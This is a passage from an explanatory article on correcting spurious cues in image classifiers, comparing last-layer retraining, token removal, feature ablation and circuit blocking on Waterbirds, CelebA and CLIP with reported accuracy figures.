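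The ox classifier used the shape of the head, which was right 90% of the time, and the ground, which was right 95% of the time. In a balanced set the ground is right only half the time, so its weight falls from 2.94 to ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, while the head keeps its weight of 2.20. Accuracy on oxen on sand rises from 0% to 90%, but accuracy on the original mixture of photographs falls from 95% to 90%, because the classifier no longer uses the ground, which was usually right in that mixture.

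Real networks show the same trade-off. The table compares last-layer retraining with two other methods, using a ResNet-50 for both datasets. Group DRO gives more weight during training to the group on which the network performs worst, and requires a group label for every image. Just Train Twice uses one network to find difficult images for training a second. The CelebA task is to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph is blond, and only 1% of the photographs show blond men. The average weights each group by its share of the training data.

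| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% | 95.3% |
| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% | 92.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% | 91.3% |

Last-layer retraining lowers average accuracy by about four percentage points on both datasets. That loss would matter if the classifier were used on the same mixture of images as in training. If birds and backgrounds occurred together at random, the retrained classifier would have higher average accuracy too.

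### What retraining shows about the original network

A new last layer can only reweight features that the frozen network already computes, so its success shows that those features distinguished the birds well. The balanced data also rule out a common problem with probes, because a classifier can't score well in every group by detecting water instead of waterbirds.

Another result suggests that the original last layer was already using information about the birds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on a version of Waterbirds where the background always matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on images with mixed backgrounds, but 94% when the same birds appeared on plain grey, without any retraining. The network could classify the birds from their own features, but the background had been outweighing them. They also found that the logits for a Waterbirds image are close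 to the sum of the logits for the bird alone and the background alone, so simple addition, as in the violin example, is a reasonable approximation for these images.

The Waterbirds network was first trained on ImageNet, which contains many birds, so it may have learned to recognise birds there. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested smaller networks without this pretraining, on images like those of Shah and colleagues, where a simple digit accompanies a more complex picture. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, these networks relied on it entirely too. Yet a linear classifier trained on balanced data could still recover the complex cue well when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, though much less well when it was a car or a truck. If the digit was wrong in just 1% of the training images, the vehicles became easy to recover as well.

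Extreme simplicity bias therefore appears mainly in how a network weighs its features. It seems to stop the network from learning the core feature only in the hardest case. In the violin example, the classifier could plausibly have usable evidence of the violin even when it answers "hair slide", but these results don't show that it does for any particular drawing.

Texture bias was harder to correct by retraining only the last layer. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on repainted photographs, its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% when the whole network was trained on such images. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Retraining the last layer on both repainted and ordinary photographs reduced that accuracy only to 74.5%, while raising shape bias to 30.6% and accuracy on ImageNet-R from 23.8% to 27.2%. One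 likely reason the gains were limited is that a ResNet-50 averages its features over all positions before the last layer, and probes recover shape less well after that step.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to medical data. They found that it can raise worst-group accuracy, but the retrained model remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Higher worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the new last layer ignores the misleading cue.

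The balanced data can also be hard to obtain. Waterbirds has four groups, but correcting for pencil strokes across ImageNet would take 2,000, because each of the 1,000 classes would need both photographs and drawings. Someone who cared only about violins and hair slides could use just four groups, though the new weights might then cause errors between other classes.

### Keeping only the tokens about hair

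Chen and colleagues removed tokens instead of changing weights. They trained a linear layer on CLIP's class token to detect grey hair in CelebA, a dataset of face photographs in which grey hair correlates with gender. The classifier had largely learned to detect men. It labelled about 84% of the men without grey hair as grey-haired and missed about 80% of the women with grey hair.

To correct this, they found the nearest text for each token in layer 12 and kept only the tokens whose text was on a list of hair words, such as "hair", "grey hair" and "hairstyle". They set all others except the class token to zero, both when training the linear layer and when testing it. The last column shows the results with random smoothing, which adds noise to make the readings more stable.

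| Group | All tokens | Only hair tokens | Only hair tokens, with random smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with grey hair | 99.67% | 97.23% | 97.23% |
| Men without grey hair | 15.85% | 74.01% | 74.80% |
| Women with grey hair | 19.68% | 58.00% | 66.56% |
| Women without grey hair | 99.67% | 98.29% | 97.80% |
| Weighted average | 58.22% | 81.66% | 83.91% |

The two groups the classifier already handled well lost at most 2.5 points, while the other two gained between 38 and 59. The classifier still misclassifies about a third of women with grey hair, now the worst group. This may be partly because the class token stays in place and keeps any gender information from earlier layers.

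With random smoothing, this edit removed an average of 43.58 of the layer's 50 tokens, far more than the roughly half a token per layer removed in the experiment with the word "ocean". The list also worked because the question was only about hair. Asking the same model about glasses would require a different list and a newly trained linear layer.

The approach is hard to apply to the violin drawing. Keeping only tokens interpreted as violin parts would assume that the image shows a violin, and a list covering the parts of all 1,000 ImageNet classes would exclude very little. Removing tokens interpreted as pencil strokes is more realistic, but the strokes also form the violin's outline.

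### Switching off single features

Features are smaller targets than tokens, since one can remove "graffiti" from a token and keep "wheel". *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* looks for the feature to remove by tracing a class score backwards through the layers. For an earlier feature with strength u and a later one with strength d, it estimates the importance of the connection as

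$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\;\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\;(u - u')$$

Here m is the class's logit minus the average logit of all classes, and u′ is the earlier feature's median strength across the dataset. As an invented example, suppose "graffiti" is 3 above its median, each unit of it adds 0.4 to "freight car", and each unit of "freight car" adds 0.5 to m. The connection then contributes about 0.5 × 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 to the score.

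The search starts in the last layer with the few features that matter most for the class. It then works back to the first layer, at each layer selecting the features most strongly connected to those already chosen. The result is a small circuit that a person can inspect.

Choosing features by their connections rather than their total effect produced circuits that better matched the network's behaviour. For an ordinary vision transformer, the score for reproducing the class logit rose from 64.9% to 74.2%, and correcting for noise in the estimated slopes raised it to 94.1%. The search takes a few seconds per image.

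The researchers used circuits like this, each from a single image, to choose which features to switch off in their test on graffiti and the objects that accompany six other classes. Switching them off raised the separation score from 0.854 to 0.904. They compare this with SpuFix, a method by Neuhaus and colleagues that analyses all the training photographs of a class and reached 0.917 with the same overall accuracy on ImageNet.

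Switching off one feature per class reduces the share of wrongly ranked image pairs from 14.6% to 9.6%, and SpuFix reduces it to 8.3%. The first method therefore achieves about four-fifths of SpuFix's improvement using a single image, while SpuFix uses the whole training set. SpuFix still leaves more than half of the errors. The accompanying objects may support the class through other features too, or the network may have too little evidence of the real object.

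Removing many features at once doesn't necessarily do better. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, chose features by comparing images with and without the spurious cue. In each layer they selected every feature j that met the condition

$$\text{average of } f_j \text{ with the cue} \;>\; \text{average of } f_j \text{ without it} + \tau$$

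where f_j is the feature's strength. They then set the selected features to zero and used a validation set to choose the threshold τ.

On Waterbirds, CLIP's worst-group accuracy rose only from 22.4% to 24.6% in the best layer, and in seven of the twelve layers it didn't change. On CelebA, where the task was to identify gender and the spurious cue was blond hair, it rose from 77.8% to 81.1%. Overall accuracy improved slightly in both cases. Joseph and colleagues could raise worst-group accuracy further, to 36.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, by accepting a loss of up to 4% in the other groups.

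The Waterbirds figures are far below the 92.9% from last-layer retraining, but the retrained network had learned from labelled Waterbirds images, while CLIP used only class names. Joseph and colleagues suggest that spread-out cues such as backgrounds are easiest to isolate in early layers, before they mix with other features, while localised cues such as hair are easiest to isolate in later layers. If they are right, pencil shading that covers a whole sheet would be closer to the difficult case of backgrounds.

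### Blocking a path through the network

Żukowska and colleagues intervened on the paths between components rather than on single features. To protect CLIP from misleading words, they compared images with and without added text, found the circuit that transmits the word's influence, and weakened it with their subtraction method. With large text, the share of images in which the word determined CLIP's answer fell from 39.1% to 2.8%. Weakening random circuits of the same size didn't have this effect.

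Blocking the wrong answer only partly restored accuracy. On the images with large text, accuracy rose from 34.7% to 50.0%, compared with the unedited model's 57.0% on clean images. About 30% of the loss therefore remained, even though CLIP hardly ever answered with the added word any more. Suppressing "hair slide" could likewise lead a classifier to give the violin another wrong label.

The correction lowered accuracy on clean images by 1.2 points for large text, but by 7.2 points for text laid out like a frame around the picture. Joseph and colleagues also tested their method against misleading text. They switched off 495 of 49,152 features, about 1%, and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points. On three collections of images with misleading text, accuracy rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. The two studies used different images and versions of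 CLIP, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better.

Finding a circuit takes much longer than comparing feature strengths, because the method has to test every connection at least once. The method may also find only one of several paths. When Żukowska and colleagues used different sets of images to find circuits for the same class, the circuits shared 60% to 80% of their combined connections. They take this as a sign that the network can do the same job in several overlapping ways. If so, a misleading cue might still affect the classification through another path after one is blocked.

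### Do you have to know the misleading cue?

Most of these methods can correct only a cue that someone has already identified or can recognise when they see it.

| Remedy | What people have to supply |
|---|---|
| Repainted training images | The suspicion that texture is the problem |
| Last-layer retraining | Images in which the cue no longer predicts the class |
| Removing tokens | Words for what to keep or what to remove |
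| Switching off a feature in a circuit | Someone who recognises the misleading feature |
| Features chosen by comparison | Images labelled for the presence of the cue |
| Blocking a path | Pairs of images with and without the cue |

Repainting is the closest to a general remedy, because it doesn't require anyone to identify which texture misleads the network about which class. But it won't remove spurious objects such as a bird feeder, which keeps its shape in any style. Inspecting circuits can in principle reveal a cue that nobody suspected, but the test described above was easier because the researchers already knew that all seven classes had spurious features.

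Another approach uses the network's own errors to find the pictures where the cue fails. Just Train Twice trains one classifier, then trains a second that gives extra weight to the pictures the first got wrong. In the ox example, a classifier that always follows the ground is wrong only about animals standing on the unusual ground, which are 5% of the photographs. If the second classifier counts each of these photographs 19 times, they weigh as much as the other 95%, and the ground no longer predicts the animal. Nobody has to identify grass or sand as the cue for this to work. In real data, the errors also include pictures that are wrongly labelled or hard for other reasons, so giving them extra weight can teach the second network mistakes.

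According to Kirichenko and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues (2023) extended last-layer retraining in a similar way. Their version withholds a random subset of the training images, then retrains the last layer on that subset, giving more weight to images the network handles badly. Withholding the images matters because a network can memorise unusual images during training and then make no errors on them. The method in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) is also meant to work without group labels.

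Methods of this kind often depend on such labels more than they seem to. Just Train Twice trains without them but uses them on the validation set to choose its settings, and Kirichenko and colleagues report that nearly all methods in the field do the same. They argue that anyone who has such labels should also use them to train the model. The approach also needs training examples that break the usual pattern. If every ox in the training photographs stood on grass, the first classifier would make no errors that could reveal its reliance on the ground.
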